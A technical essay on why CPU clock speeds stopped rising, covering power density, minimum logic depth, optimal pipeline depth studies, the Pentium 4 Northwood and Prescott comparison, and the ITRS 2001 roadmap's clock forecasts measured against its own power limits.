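| 0.7 (Dennard's rule) | 1.43 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.84 (square root of 0.7) | 2 | 2.0 | 8 |
| constant | 1 | 1.43 | 2.9 |
| constant | 1.43 | 2.04 | 8.5 |
| constant | 2 | 2.9 | 23 |

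In the fourth row, the 100-square-millimetre chip that gave off 50 watts at 1 GHz would shrink to 49 square millimetres at 1.43 GHz and still give off 50 watts. Filling the freed space with a second copy brings the total to 100 watts. After three such generations, a chip of about the original size runs at 2.9 GHz and gives off 400 watts.

In the third row, the clock stops rising altogether, but power density still grows by 43% per generation if voltage is constant and every new transistor is as busy as the old ones. To limit the heat, designers have to leave more of the chip idle or fill it with circuits that switch less often. Gelsinger recommended larger caches for this reason, since memory uses about a tenth as much power as logic.

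Power density rose less than the formula predicts. From the 80386 to the Pentium 4, feature size shrank 16-fold, supply voltage fell about 4-fold and clock speed rose 200-fold. Danowitz and colleagues calculate from these figures that power density should have risen 200-fold (16 × 200 / 4²), but they measured a rise of about 32-fold. A 16-fold shrink takes about eight generations, each multiplying feature size by 0.7. The calculated rise is therefore about 1.9-fold per generation, close to the table's second row, and the measured rise is about 1.5-fold.

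Danowitz and colleagues credit the difference to better circuits and designs, such as clock gating, which stops the clock signal in idle parts of the chip. In their comparison of total power, the saving grew to about eightfold, then stopped growing. Clock gating is a one-time gain, because a designer can switch off an idle block only once. Naffziger reported that AMD's next cores would gate off well over half their clocks even in demanding code, and that existing designs already had most of the big savings.

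Horowitz and colleagues found a similar 30-fold rise in power density. They attribute it mainly to designers raising clock speed faster than gate speed improved, using deeper pipelines and other methods. Shortening the cycle this way didn't involve shrinking the transistors, so no drop in capacitance or voltage offset the added heat.

Gelsinger extended these trends in his 2001 talk to estimate the power of Intel's leading processors through 2008. He assumed that every two years transistor count and clock frequency would each double, chips would grow 14% larger, and supply voltage would fall only slightly. His text gives no wattages, but they can be estimated from his assumptions. If voltage is constant, power grows by a factor of 2 × 0.7 × 2 = 2.8 every two years. If voltage falls by 15% each time, power about doubles. Starting from the 100 watts that Borkar gave in 1999, four such steps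 give between 1,700 and 6,100 watts. Gelsinger called the results "prohibitively large for any practical application," but in the same talk he predicted clock speeds of 20 to 30 GHz for 2010.

### The minimum amount of logic per cycle

Logic depth also has a lower limit, though a less absolute one than the leakage slope. Agarwal and colleagues derive it from two additions in consecutive cycles, where the second needs the result of the first. This requires a whole addition to fit in one cycle. The fastest 64-bit adder they cite takes 5.5 FO4. The cycle must also leave time to capture the result and send it back to the adder's input, so they considered a cycle of eight FO4 difficult and anything shorter perhaps impossible.

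Hrishikesh and colleagues measured part of that extra time. They simulated a latch, the storage element between stages, and moved the data's arrival closer to the end of the clock pulse until the latch failed to hold the right value. They then added published figures for errors in the clock signal to the result.

| Overhead in each cycle | FO4 |
|---|---|
| Latch | 1.0 |
| Clock skew (the signal reaches different parts of the chip at different times) | 0.3 |
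| Clock jitter (successive cycles differ slightly in length) | 0.5 |
| Total | 1.8 |

The adder and the overhead together take 7.3 FO4, so an 8-FO4 cycle leaves 0.7 FO4 for sending the result back. The overhead doesn't shrink with the cycle, and it takes up 11% of a 16-FO4 cycle but 23% of an 8-FO4 one.

The shape of the clock pulse sets a separate minimum on the length of a cycle. The clock signal travels through a long chain of amplifying inverters to reach every part of the chip. Within each cycle it has to rise fully, stay high long enough for the latches to respond, and fall fully. If the pulse is too short, an inverter's output starts to fall before it has finished rising, and the pulse narrows at each step until it disappears. Because inverters set this minimum, it stays at the same number of FO4 delays as transistors shrink.

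The minimum of six to eight FO4 applies strictly only to conventional designs. Designers can split an addition over two cycles, as the Pentium 4 did in its double-speed arithmetic units, if they accept that some instructions wait longer for their inputs. Deeper pipelines also eventually hurt performance, which is a separate limit, and the best depth for speed is close to the same minimum. In 1999, however, the industry's roadmap assumed cycles as short as 5.6 FO4 by the 50-nanometre generation. After 1.8 FO4 of overhead, that leaves 3.8 FO4 for logic, which is too little for one 64-bit addition.

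Wires add a delay that the FO4 count leaves out. Dennard and colleagues warned that shrinking a wire raises its resistance, so signals on it take as long as before while the gates around it get faster. If the wire has to stay the same length, the delay increases. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that a signal takes 170 picoseconds to travel 5 millimetres in a 250-nanometre process and 390 in a 35-nanometre one. By their gate-delay rule, the delay rises from about 2 FO4 to 31, or from a quarter of an eight-FO4 cycle to nearly four cycles. Extra pipeline stages keep such a wire from limiting the clock, but the program waits longer for its data.

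### Which limit stopped the clock

By 2004 the power limit and the logic-depth limit were both close enough to be plausible causes of the stall, but they would have affected clock speed differently. If designers had reached the minimum logic depth and nothing else had changed, clock speed would have kept rising with gate speed, by about 1.43 times per generation. Its growth rate would have fallen by about half, and new records would still have come every two or three years. The power limit can stop clock speed from rising at all, because at constant voltage any increase in frequency adds power. The fastest processors stopped getting much faster even though their gates continued to improve, which fits the power limit and not the depth limit.

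How much deeper the pipeline could have gone depends on the gate delay one uses. The Pentium 4 of 2001 was already at the minimum cycle by the 360-picosecond rule, but it had 20 FO4 per cycle by the delay that Intel's engineers gave. With Intel's delay, the 90 picoseconds of overhead come to 3.6 FO4 and the adder brings the minimum to about nine, so the designers could still have cut the cycle by a factor of 2.2. The 2 GHz Pentium 4 supports Intel's figure, because its arithmetic units ran at 4 GHz. Their cycle of 250 picoseconds is 10 FO4 by Intel's figure but only 3.9 by the rule, which would leave about two gate delays for useful work after overhead.

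The designers then went back to longer cycles, which is better evidence than either estimate. If they had run out of logic to remove, they would have had good reason to stay at the minimum and benefit from faster gates. Naffziger's chart of pipeline stages rises to a peak at Prescott in 2004 and drops for Intel's Core 2 in 2006, and he credits the more moderate designs with about twice the power efficiency. Danowitz and colleagues say that very short cycles are possible, and may even be best for performance, but waste energy.

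A forecaster in 2001 could have compared the limits by estimating how many generations remained before each was reached. Removing logic had raised clock speed about 1.4 times per generation, so a remaining factor of 2.2 would have lasted a little over two generations. Power density was on course to double or nearly triple each generation once voltage stopped falling, so a chip within a factor of two of what its cooler could handle had less than one generation left.

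The two limits are also linked, so adding up the remaining gains would have been a mistake. Cutting the cycle by the full factor of 2.2 multiplies switching power by 2.2 at the same voltage. The extra pipeline depth was physically possible, but the chip could no longer handle the heat it would have produced.

### What high-k gates and FinFETs restored

High-k insulators reduced tunnelling. A layer's capacitance is proportional to k, the material's dielectric constant, divided by the layer's thickness. Silicon dioxide has a k of 3.9, so a material with a k of 20 can be five times as thick and give the gate the same control over the channel. The extra thickness blocks most of the tunnelling current. Iwai reports transistors that worked well with an insulator equivalent to 0.37 nanometres of silicon dioxide, thinner than the 0.5 nanometres where the ITRS expected progress to level off. He also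 says high-k gates reduce the variation in threshold voltage between transistors.

The new material did not change the 60-millivolt minimum, which comes from temperature. Semiconductor Engineering notes that high-k gates helped but that threshold voltage has still not shrunk in step with feature size. Intel's fastest 45-nanometre chip, from the first generation with the new insulator, had a clock speed only 11% higher than its 65-nanometre predecessor's.

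In an ordinary transistor, the gate lies on top of a flat channel. FinFETs go further by making the channel a thin upright fin and wrapping the gate around its sides, so the gate has much more control over the channel than the silicon underneath does. This brings the fraction (Cox + CD + Cit) / Cox in Iwai's formula closer to 1. Iwai considered such multi-sided gates the most promising way to suppress leakage.

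The leakage table puts an upper bound on the gain from better gates. A transistor with a slope of 90 millivolts and a threshold of 300 millivolts leaks 1/2,150 of its threshold current. A perfect transistor, with a slope of 60 millivolts, leaks the same share at a threshold of 200 millivolts. Better gates can therefore lower the threshold by at most a third without adding leakage. If the supply voltage also falls by a third, that alone cuts switching energy by 56%, slightly more than the 51% from the voltage cut in a single Dennard shrink. Designers can get this gain only once because the fraction cannot go below 1.

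## Find where further use costs more than it gains

Designers often stop using a source of performance before it reaches its physical limit, because each further step adds less speed and more heat than the last. By the gate delay that Intel's engineers gave, designers could still have shortened the 2 GHz Pentium 4's cycle by a factor of 2.2, yet within five years the industry was making cycles longer. A forecast should therefore estimate where the next step stops being worthwhile, as well as where it becomes impossible.

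### The best pipeline depth in a simple model

To keep its pipeline full, a processor has to predict which instruction comes next at each branch (an "if" in the program). When the prediction is wrong, it discards the instructions it started after the branch and restarts from the correct one. Stages also sit empty when an instruction needs a result that isn't ready. Engineers call such events hazards. Each one wastes more cycles in a deep pipeline than in a shallow one, so IPC falls as depth grows.

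Two IBM researchers, Hartstein and Puzak (2002), in *The optimum pipeline depth for a microprocessor*, worked out the trade-off in theory and then tested it on 35 applications. In simplified form, their result is

time per instruction ∝ (t_o + t_p/p) × (1 + h × p)

- t_o is the overhead in each stage, for storing the result and allowing for errors in the clock signal, in FO4.
- t_p is all the logic an instruction passes through from one end of the pipeline to the other, in FO4.
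- p is the number of stages.
- h is the hazard cost per stage: hazards per instruction, times the average share of the pipeline that each one stalls, times the number of instructions the processor completes per cycle when nothing stalls.

The first bracket is the length of a cycle, which shrinks as p grows. The second is the number of cycles per instruction, compared with a processor that never stalls, and it grows with p. Multiplying the brackets out gives four terms:

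t_o + h × t_p + t_p/p + h × t_o × p

Only the last two depend on the depth. Their product is the same at every depth, and two numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Setting them equal gives the best depth:

p = √(t_p / (h × t_o))

Suppose a processor has 140 FO4 of logic in total and 2.5 FO4 of overhead per stage. It completes two instructions per cycle when not stalled, meets a hazard every ten instructions, and loses 60% of the pipeline to each hazard, so h is 0.1 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.12. The best depth is √(140 / (0.12 × 2.5)), or about 22 stages. The table compares other depths with that one.

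| Stages | Cycle | Clock speed | Program speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.8 FO4 | 34% | 73% |
| 11 | 15.2 FO4 | 58% | 91% |
| 15 | 11.8 FO4 | 75% | 97% |
| 22 | 8.9 FO4 | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 7.2 FO4 | 124% | 98% |
| 44 | 5.7 FO4 | 156% | 90% |

The curve is very flat near its peak. Going from 11 to 22 stages raises the clock by 72% but speeds up programs by less than 10%. Going on to 30 stages raises the clock again but slows programs down. At half or double the best depth, programs lose only about 10% of their speed. One reason is that h × t_p, which is 16.8 FO4 here and more than half of the total time per instruction at the best depth, doesn't shrink as stages are added. After a hazard, work has to pass through the logic again, and dividing that logic into more stages doesn't reduce the time this takes.

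Designers have little reason to stop at a flat peak, particularly if customers buy on clock speed. In *Optimizing Pipelines for Power and Performance*, also from IBM, Srinivasan, Brooks and colleagues call the urge to pick the highest frequency a "known weakness even among savvy end users."

The best pipeline depth, beyond which adding stages no longer helps, also depends on the programs and on the rest of the design, unlike the 60-millivolt limit on leakage. Halving the hazards, for example with a better branch predictor, multiplies the best depth by √2, to about 31 stages. Completing more instructions per cycle reduces it, because every stalled cycle then wastes more work.

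### Three estimates from 2002

Three studies in 2002, including Hartstein and Puzak's, looked for the pipeline depth that gives the highest speed. Srinivasan and colleagues put all three results on one scale.

| Study | Design | Overhead | Best cycle, overhead included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartstein and Puzak | IBM processor handling four instructions at once | 3 FO4 | 8.5 to 10.7 FO4 |
| Hrishikesh and colleagues | similar to Compaq's Alpha 21264 | 1.8 FO4 | about 8 FO4 |
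| Sprangle and Carmean | similar to the Pentium 4 | 3.6 FO4 | 9.9 FO4 |

Hrishikesh and colleagues varied the useful logic per stage from 2 to 16 FO4 and simulated 500 million instructions from each of 18 SPEC 2000 programs. Integer programs, which have many branches, ran fastest with 6 FO4 per stage. Scientific programs that work through large tables of numbers have fewer hazards and ran fastest with 4. In a simpler version of the processor that issues instructions in order, cutting the logic per stage from 10 to 6 FO4 raised the clock speed by 50% but performance by about 9%, much like the flat stretch in the simple model.

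By the formula, raising the overhead from 1 to 5 FO4 should make the best pipeline √5, or about 2.2, times shallower. But in the simulation by Hrishikesh and colleagues, the best amount of logic per stage stayed at 6 FO4 throughout that range. They rounded each delay up to whole cycles, and the flat peak is hard to locate exactly, so part of the shift could be hidden. Still, the formula is a safer guide to the shape of the trade-off than to a particular chip's best depth.

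Earlier machines had a longer optimal clock cycle because they lacked caches. A 1986 study of the Cray-1S, a supercomputer without caches, found an optimum equivalent to 10.9 FO4 of logic per cycle on ordinary code. When Hrishikesh and colleagues removed the caches from their simulated processor and gave it the Cray's 12-cycle memory, the optimum rose from 6 FO4 to 11. Caches had therefore made it worthwhile to run the clock nearly twice as fast, and a forecaster working before they were common would have predicted the end of useful pipelining too early.

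Sprangle and Carmean started from a 2 GHz Pentium 4, whose 500-picosecond cycle consists of 410 picoseconds of useful work and 90 of overhead. Detecting and correcting a wrong guess at a branch takes 20 of these cycles, or 8,200 picoseconds of useful work. Dividing that work among 52 stages gives 158 picoseconds each, and adding the overhead makes the cycle about 248 picoseconds, which doubles the clock speed. They simulated how much the number of instructions per cycle (IPC) falls for every cycle added to each of the four paths that matter most.

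| Path | Cycles at 2 GHz | Cycles at twice the clock | IPC lost per added cycle | IPC left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.5 | 1 | 4.76% | 98% |
| First-level cache | 2 | 4.5 | 2.04% | 95% |
| Second-level cache | 12 | 32 | 0.54% | 90% |
| Wrong guess at a branch | 20 | 52 | 0.45% | 87% |

Together the four losses leave about 72% of the original IPC, so doubling the clock speed makes the processor about 44% faster (2 × 0.72 = 1.44). Lengthening the branch path reduces IPC least per added cycle but most in total, because it adds 32 cycles.

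Even the 44% gain depends on caches growing enough to keep the share of time spent waiting for memory constant. With the original 256-kilobyte cache, programs spent 28% of their time waiting for memory, and the gain from a deeper pipeline alone is closer to 30%. The 35% to 90% range in Sprangle and Carmean's conclusion includes the benefit of larger caches, which Intel could have added without changing the pipeline.

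The three studies agree well on the best cycle length, but not on how far existing chips were from it. Hrishikesh and colleagues used the 360-picosecond rule, which put Intel's latest processor at 12 FO4, and concluded that the industry was already close to the optimum. Sprangle and Carmean used a 25-picosecond delay, which put the Pentium 4 at 20 FO4, with half its cycle left to remove. They discuss power in only one sentence, noting that deeper pipelines and wider designs both increase it.

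### Counting the power

Any designer can get more speed by raising the supply voltage, which makes it a useful baseline for judging a deeper pipeline. Clock speed rises roughly in proportion to voltage, and switching power rises with voltage squared times frequency, so 1% more speed takes about 3% more power. If a deeper pipeline adds more than 3% to power for each 1% of speed, the designer would do better to keep the shorter pipeline and raise the voltage.

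Dividing the cube of a processor's speed by its power gives a single score that accounts for the extra power needed to gain speed by raising the voltage. Changing only the voltage leaves the score the same, so a design change raises it only if it adds speed with less extra power than a higher voltage would need for the same gain.

The simple model can include power if we assume that all the power goes into the storage elements between stages and that clock gating covers every idle stage. Each instruction then uses energy in proportion to the number of stages it passes through, so power is proportional to depth times speed.

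| Stages | Program speed | Power | Speed cubed ÷ power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73% | 20% | 1.93 |
| 11 | 91% | 46% | 1.67 |
| 15 | 97% | 66% | 1.39 |
| 22 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 30 | 98% | 133% | 0.70 |

The best score is at about six stages instead of 22. Between 15 and 22 stages, each extra 1% of speed takes about 15% more power, five times as much as getting it by raising the voltage. The assumption exaggerates the savings, because real chips also use power in logic and caches that a shallower pipeline would keep, but the best depth would still be less than 22 stages without it.

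Srinivasan and colleagues used circuit-level power measurements from a then-current PowerPC processor to build more than 400 equations for over 60 parts of the chip, then scaled the equations to deeper and shallower pipelines. When they counted both power and performance, the best cycle time for a set of SPEC 2000 programs was about 18 FO4, roughly twice as long as the three estimates based on speed alone. They also found that over a range of pipeline depths, more speed reduced efficiency only modestly, but beyond that range efficiency dropped sharply.

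IBM researchers extended the theory in 2003 and tested it on 55 workloads. For speed alone, the best design had 22 stages and a cycle of 8.9 FO4. For speed cubed per watt, it had about eight stages and a cycle of 20 FO4. Designs with no pipeline did best on scores that give power more weight, such as speed per watt or speed squared per watt. The best depth therefore depends heavily on how much extra power a buyer will accept for more speed, and the owners of a battery-powered laptop and a database server could reasonably choose different exponents for speed.

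Their result also depended on how quickly storage elements multiply as the pipeline deepens, and on leakage. Splitting a stage in two can more than double the number of storage elements, because there may be more intermediate values to hold in the middle of a calculation. A small change in the assumed growth shifted the best cycle from 22.5 to 17 FO4. More leakage favoured deeper pipelines. In one program, the optimum went from seven stages with no leakage to 14 when leakage made up 90% of the power. Leakage grows only with the number of transistors, while switching power also grows with clock speed, so a faster clock raises total power by a smaller proportion on a leaky chip.

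At Intel's own gate delay, the Pentium 4's 20-FO4 cycle of 2001 was already at or near the IBM optimum, which takes power into account. The cycle could still have been shortened by a factor of 2.2 before reaching the physical limit, or by a factor of two before reaching the speed-only optimum, but there was almost no room to shorten it before reaching the power-aware optimum.

### An early warning about wires

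Agarwal and colleagues warned in 2000 that faster clocks would soon bring little extra performance, for a reason unrelated to heat. Because a wire of a given length gets slower while the clock speeds up, a signal covers less and less of the chip in one cycle. They calculated that in a 35-nanometre process, a signal could reach less than 0.4% of the chip's area in a cycle of 8 FO4, and only 1.4% in a cycle of 16 FO4.

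They simulated a processor similar to the Alpha 21264 in seven processes, from 250 nanometres (1997) to 35 (projected for 2014). The three clock targets were a cycle of 16 FO4, a cycle of 8 FO4, and the speeds in the industry's roadmap, which implied a cycle of 5.9 FO4 at 35 nanometres. For each target they tried two ways of coping with slow wires. The first kept caches and other structures the same size and gave them more pipeline stages. The second shrank the structures so that the processor could still reach them in about the same number of cycles. The table gives performance at 35 nanometres as a multiple of the performance of the 250-nanometre processor with a 16-FO4 cycle and full-size structures.

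| Clock target | Clock at 35 nm | Same size, more stages | Smaller structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 FO4 | 4.96 GHz | 6.04× | 7.38× |
| 8 FO4 | 9.92 GHz | 7.16× | 7.21× |
| Roadmap | 13.5 GHz | 7.46× | 6.95× |

The clocks differ by a factor of 2.7, yet the results are nearly the same, and with smaller structures the slowest clock gave the fastest processor. At the roadmap's clock, even a 512-byte cache, far too small to be useful, would have needed three cycles to deliver its data. In the best case, performance would grow 12.5% a year for 17 years, compared with the 50–60% the industry was used to. At 55% a year, it would have grown 1,720-fold over the same period. By the paper's calculation, a chip with an 8-FO4 clock would have to complete 150 instructions per cycle to reach a thousandfold gain.

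Agarwal and colleagues made a generous assumption by leaving out the overhead of storage elements and clock errors, which would take up nearly a quarter of an 8 FO4 cycle. But they also kept the basic design of the core fixed, with no improvements in branch prediction or compilers. The 12.5% is therefore a limit for one kind of processor, and they concluded that the industry would need substantially different ones.

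A reasonable objection to the wire argument was that shrinking an unchanged core shortens its wires along with its gates, so wire delay does little harm. Agarwal and colleagues accepted this but replied that designers had always used their extra transistors to build larger and more complex cores, whose wires don't get shorter. Sprangle and Carmean argued instead that slow wires need not hold down the clock, as the Pentium 4 had already proved by giving long wires their own pipeline stages. Both arguments can be right, since the extra stages still add to the time lost on a wrong guess.

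The clock forecast for the 16-FO4 case was close to the speeds chips later reached. It gives 3.47 GHz at 50 nanometres, and Intel's fastest 45-nanometre desktop chips ran at 3.33 GHz. It gives about 5 GHz at 35 nanometres, and IBM sold a 5.5 GHz mainframe processor made on a 32-nanometre process in 2012, although most desktop chips of that generation stayed at or below about 4 GHz. But the forecast has clock speed rising steadily by 12% a year, whereas real clock speeds rose faster at first, because designers fitted fewer FO4 delays into each cycle. They reached 3.8 GHz in 2004, then stalled until the forecast reached similar speeds.

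The simulations left out power, and nothing else in the model limited clock speed, so all three clock targets keep rising until 2014. A reader in 2000 would have learned that clock speed was about to become a poor way to gain performance, but not that it would soon stop growing.

### Pollack's rule

Extra transistors also brought diminishing returns. Gelsinger compared each new Intel design with its predecessor shrunk to the same process, such as the 80486 with an 80386 shrunk to one micron. The new design typically took twice the area and gave 1.4 times the performance. This is the pattern behind Pollack's square-root rule.

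If power grows in proportion to area, a core twice the size has only about 71% of the performance per watt (1.41 ÷ 2). Under the rule, performance keeps rising with core size, whereas it peaks at a certain pipeline depth. But each increase in speed takes a proportionally larger increase in power.

With an exponent of 0.5, 1% more performance takes about 2% more area and power. With the exponents that Danowitz and colleagues measured, it takes about 2.2% more area (exponent 0.46) and about 2.7% more transistors (0.37). All three figures are below the 3% more power needed to gain 1% in performance by raising voltage, so larger cores were still worth building when deeper pipelines no longer were. The margin is thin at the lowest exponent, and the comparison assumes that every part of the core uses the same power per unit of area, which is not true of caches.

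### Northwood and Prescott

Intel's last two main versions of the Pentium 4 provide a test of these estimates. Northwood, made at 130 nanometres, kept the 20-stage pipeline. Prescott followed at 90 nanometres in early 2004 with more than 30 stages and a second-level cache twice as large.

| | Northwood | Prescott |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 130 nm | 90 nm |
| Pipeline stages | 20 | more than 30 |
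| Second-level cache | 512 KB | 1 MB |
| Rated heat output at 3.2 GHz | 82 W | 103 W |

By Sprangle and Carmean's figures, Prescott should be about 2% slower than its predecessor at the same clock. Ten extra stages in the branch path, at 0.45% each, reduce performance by about 4%. Prescott's first-level cache also takes four cycles to respond instead of two, which reduces performance by another 4%. Sprangle and Carmean assume that time lost to memory falls with the square root of cache size, so doubling the second-level cache gains back about 7%. Reviewers who ran the two processors at equal clocks in 2004 generally found them close, with Prescott somewhat behind in many programs. Prescott needed a larger cache just to stay roughly level, and its rated heat output was 26% higher.

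Intel expected a higher clock speed to make up for this. Spreading the same 8,200 picoseconds of work over 30 stages instead of 20 shortens the cycle from 500 to 363 picoseconds, which raises the clock speed by 38%. An ordinary shrink raises it by another 43%. Together, these gains would take the fastest 130-nanometre Pentium 4 from 3,466 MHz to about 6.8 GHz, but Prescott reached only 3.8 GHz. The estimate is somewhat high because it assumes Prescott had no more logic to divide up than its predecessor, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 3 GHz. Power is a better explanation. At an unchanged voltage, a Prescott running at 6.8 GHz would have given off around 200 watts, and Intel cancelled Prescott's planned successor the same year.

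The comparison doesn't show how much of the extra heat came from the deeper pipeline, because Prescott also had more transistors, and its 90-nanometre transistors leaked more current. Even so, moving an unchanged design to a new process generation would normally have cut its power at the same clock speed, and Prescott's power went up.

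## Check what the published forecasts rest on

Three years before Intel cancelled Prescott's successor, the 2001 edition of the industry's joint roadmap forecast clock speeds of 11.5 GHz by 2010 and 28.8 GHz by 2016. The people who wrote it knew the technology as well as anyone did. But a table of future clock speeds is useful evidence only if it is based on more than the past trend, so a forecaster has to find out where the numbers came from.

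### The 2001 roadmap and the chips that followed

The 2001 edition of the ITRS was the work of 839 experts from five regions. Allan, Edenfeld, Joyner and colleagues (2002) reprinted its clock table in *2001 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*. The comparison below pairs some of its figures with the highest clock speed that any mainstream desktop chip had reached by the corresponding year.

| Year | Forecast | Fastest mainstream desktop chip so far | Forecast ÷ actual |
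|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1,684 MHz | 2,000 MHz | 0.84 |
| 2002 | 2,317 MHz | 3,060 MHz | 0.76 |
| 2003 | 3,088 MHz | 3,200 MHz | 0.97 |
| 2004 | 3,990 MHz | 3,800 MHz | 1.05 |
| 2005 | 5,173 MHz | 3,800 MHz | 1.36 |
| 2007 | 6,739 MHz | 3,800 MHz | 1.8 |
| 2010 | 11,511 MHz | 3,800 MHz | 3.0 |
| 2016 | 28,751 MHz | about 4,400 MHz | 6.5 |

The 2016 chip reached its speed only in temporary boosts. AMD had released a desktop processor with a 5 GHz boost in 2013. Counting it would lower the last factor to 5.8, but it was rated at 220 watts and few people bought one.

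The roadmap's forecast was too low for three years and within 5% in the fourth. Anyone who checked it against new products at the end of 2004 would have concluded that it was reliable, perhaps cautious. Those four years were a poor test because designers were still shortening the clock cycle and chips could still take more heat. The forecast began to fail as soon as both conditions changed.

### How the authors calculated a clock speed

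The ITRS describes the method, and anyone can reproduce it. The authors let the logic depth fall until it reached 16 FO4 during the 90-nanometre generation, then held it there. They took one FO4 as about 14 times CV/I, the time a transistor needs to move its own charge. This gives

clock frequency = 1 / (FO4 per cycle × 14 × CV/I)

*ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002), a set of slides by the chair of the roadmap's design group, lists the CV/I values that the roadmap's transistor group supplied. Dividing each forecast cycle time by the FO4 delay gives the logic depth that the forecast assumed.

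| Year | CV/I | FO4 delay | Forecast clock | Implied logic depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.63 ps | 22.8 ps | 1,684 MHz | 26 FO4 |
| 2003 | 1.16 ps | 16.2 ps | 3,088 MHz | 20 FO4 |
| 2005 | 0.86 ps | 12.0 ps | 5,173 MHz | 16 FO4 |
| 2010 | 0.39 ps | 5.5 ps | 11,511 MHz | 16 FO4 |
| 2016 | 0.16 ps | 2.2 ps | 28,751 MHz | 16 FO4 |

The last row comes to 15.5 before rounding because the slides give CV/I to only two digits. From 2005 on, all the forecast growth comes from faster transistors. The clock rises 5.6-fold in eleven years, or 17% a year. Kahng gives the same 17% as the transistor group's goal and describes it as the historical rate. The 28.8 GHz forecast for 2016 is therefore an extrapolation of the past growth in gate speed, with one last reduction in logic depth added at the start.

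The forecast handled the one-time gain from fitting fewer gate delays into each cycle well. It gave three reasons why the clock could no longer double in each generation, including that a cycle of 14 to 16 FO4 was a practical minimum for reading the first-level cache or adding two 64-bit numbers. One of Kahng's slides states that there would be "no more doubling of clock frequency at each node". The forecast was wrong about the recurring gain from faster gates, which had always depended on a falling voltage.

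Kahng's slides also list what the transistor group had to assume to keep gates speeding up by 17% a year. The threshold voltage of high-performance transistors falls from 190 millivolts in 2001 to 21 in 2010 and 3 in 2013. A transistor with a 3-millivolt threshold is almost on when it is meant to be off. The current through a switched-off transistor rises a thousandfold between 2001 and 2016, and its share of the full current goes from about 1/93,000 to 1/150. A reader who knew that leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls could have seen from the threshold row alone that something was wrong, though that row was in a different table from the clock speeds.

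### The power limit in the same tables

The 2001 roadmap also specified how much power a chip could use. In the tables that Allan and colleagues reprinted, the allowance for a high-performance processor with a heatsink rises from 130 watts in 2001 to 288 in 2016, while supply voltage falls from 1.1 to 0.4 volts. Nobody had used the power allowance to limit the forecast clock speed, although these figures are enough to do so.

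The roadmap held chip area constant. On a chip of constant area, the capacitance of all the circuits together grows in inverse proportion to feature size, as long as every new transistor is as busy as the old ones. Rearranging P = aCV²f then gives the clock speed that the allowance can support:

clock growth = power growth / (capacitance growth × voltage growth²)

For 2010, power grows by a factor of 1.68 (218 ÷ 130) and capacitance by a factor of 2.89 (130 ÷ 45 nanometres), while the square of voltage falls to 0.30 of its earlier value (0.6 ÷ 1.1, squared). The clock can then grow by a factor of 1.68 ÷ (2.89 × 0.30), or 1.95, from 1,684 MHz to about 3.3 GHz.

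| Year | Supply voltage | Power allowance | Forecast clock | Clock within the allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.7 V | 190 W | 6.7 GHz | 3.0 GHz |
| 2010 | 0.6 V | 218 W | 11.5 GHz | 3.3 GHz |
| 2013 | 0.5 V | 251 W | 19.3 GHz | 3.9 GHz |
| 2016 | 0.4 V | 288 W | 28.8 GHz | 4.8 GHz |

The last column is very close to what chipmakers went on to sell, partly by luck. The calculation assumes that voltage would fall to 0.4 volts, which never happened. At 0.9 volts, it gives less than 1 GHz for 2016. Real chips were faster because designers left more of each chip idle and filled more of it with cache. The calculation also leaves out leakage, which the planned threshold voltages would have made severe. It isn't accurate enough to forecast clock speed, but it shows that the roadmap's clock speed was more than twice what its power allowance could support by 2007, and six times by 2016.

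The 288-watt allowance was itself generous. The ITRS expected affordable forced-air cooling to reach 50 watts per square centimetre by the end of the period. For the 310-square-millimetre chip it assumed, that is 155 watts, about half the allowance.

Allan and colleagues knew about the conflict and put the overshoot by the end of the roadmap at more than 25-fold. That is about four times the figure calculated above, and leakage probably accounts for much of the difference. Kahng's slides present the same gap as a task for designers in the line "25x improvement needed by 2016". The roadmap kept the clock forecast and listed the missing factor as an improvement that someone would have to find. Such an entry is easy to overlook in a long document, so a forecaster should search for lines containing "needed" or "required" and ask where the improvement would come from.

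### From doubling to 4% a year

Earlier and later editions show how slowly the clock forecast was revised. The ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics*, from its 2000 update, reprints the 1999 edition's figures of 3,500 MHz for 2005, 6,000 for 2008, 10,000 for 2011 and 13,500 for 2014. The 2007 edition says that every edition through 2000 forecast that the clock would double in each generation, but the 1999 figures rise about 1.7-fold per generation, and only 1.35-fold in the last one.

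| Edition | What set the growth | Clock for 2010 | Clock for 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | about 1.7× per generation | 8.4 GHz (interpolated) | none, as the table ends in 2014 |
| 2001 | shorter cycles to 2005, then transistor speed | 11.5 GHz | 28.8 GHz |
| 2007 | about 8% a year, with a limit on power | 5.9 GHz | 9.2 GHz |
| Actual desktop record | | 3.8 GHz | about 4.4 GHz |

The 1999 edition forecast 3,500 MHz for 2005, only 8% below the actual record. Chipmakers had been shrinking transistors faster than planned, so the 2001 edition, published three years before the stall, cut its forecast for the printed gate length of 2005 processors from 65 nanometres to 45. It also raised the speed forecast by almost half, which made it less accurate.

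One of Kahng's charts includes a slower forecast, a scenario "without innovation" from the 2000 update, in which clock speed grows only as fast as gates shrink. It doubles every four years until 2005 and every six years after that, reaching 3.4 GHz in 2011 and 4.8 GHz in 2014. Intel's fastest desktop chips ran at 3.9 and 4.4 GHz in those years. But the scenario's figure for 2005 was 1.7 GHz, less than half the real one, because it left out the shorter cycles. Its forecast was close for 2011 because it left out both the last burst of growth and the stall that followed, and the two errors roughly cancelled.

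The editions after 2001 continued to tie clock speed to transistor speed. Some held the cycle at 12 FO4 instead of 16, which makes the clock a third faster with the same transistors. The 2005 edition, published a year after Intel had given up on faster clocks, still projected that clock speed would grow by 17% a year through 2022.

The clock model changed in 2007, when it included a power limit for the first time. The ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007) forecasts clock speeds of 4.7 GHz for that year, 5.875 GHz for 2010 and 14.3 GHz for 2022, with growth of about 8% a year "or less". It explains that makers had settled at about 120 watts per processor because of the cost of packages and cooling, although a footnote to the clock table uses 200 watts. Earlier arguments against very deep pipelines had mentioned heat, but heat had never determined the forecast figures. The transistor group kept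 its 17% target, so from then on the roadmap projected that gates would speed up twice as fast as clocks.

According to the ITRS's *Design* (2007), a single working group was by then responsible for the models of clock frequency, layout density and power dissipation. That should have made it easier to use one model as a limit on another.

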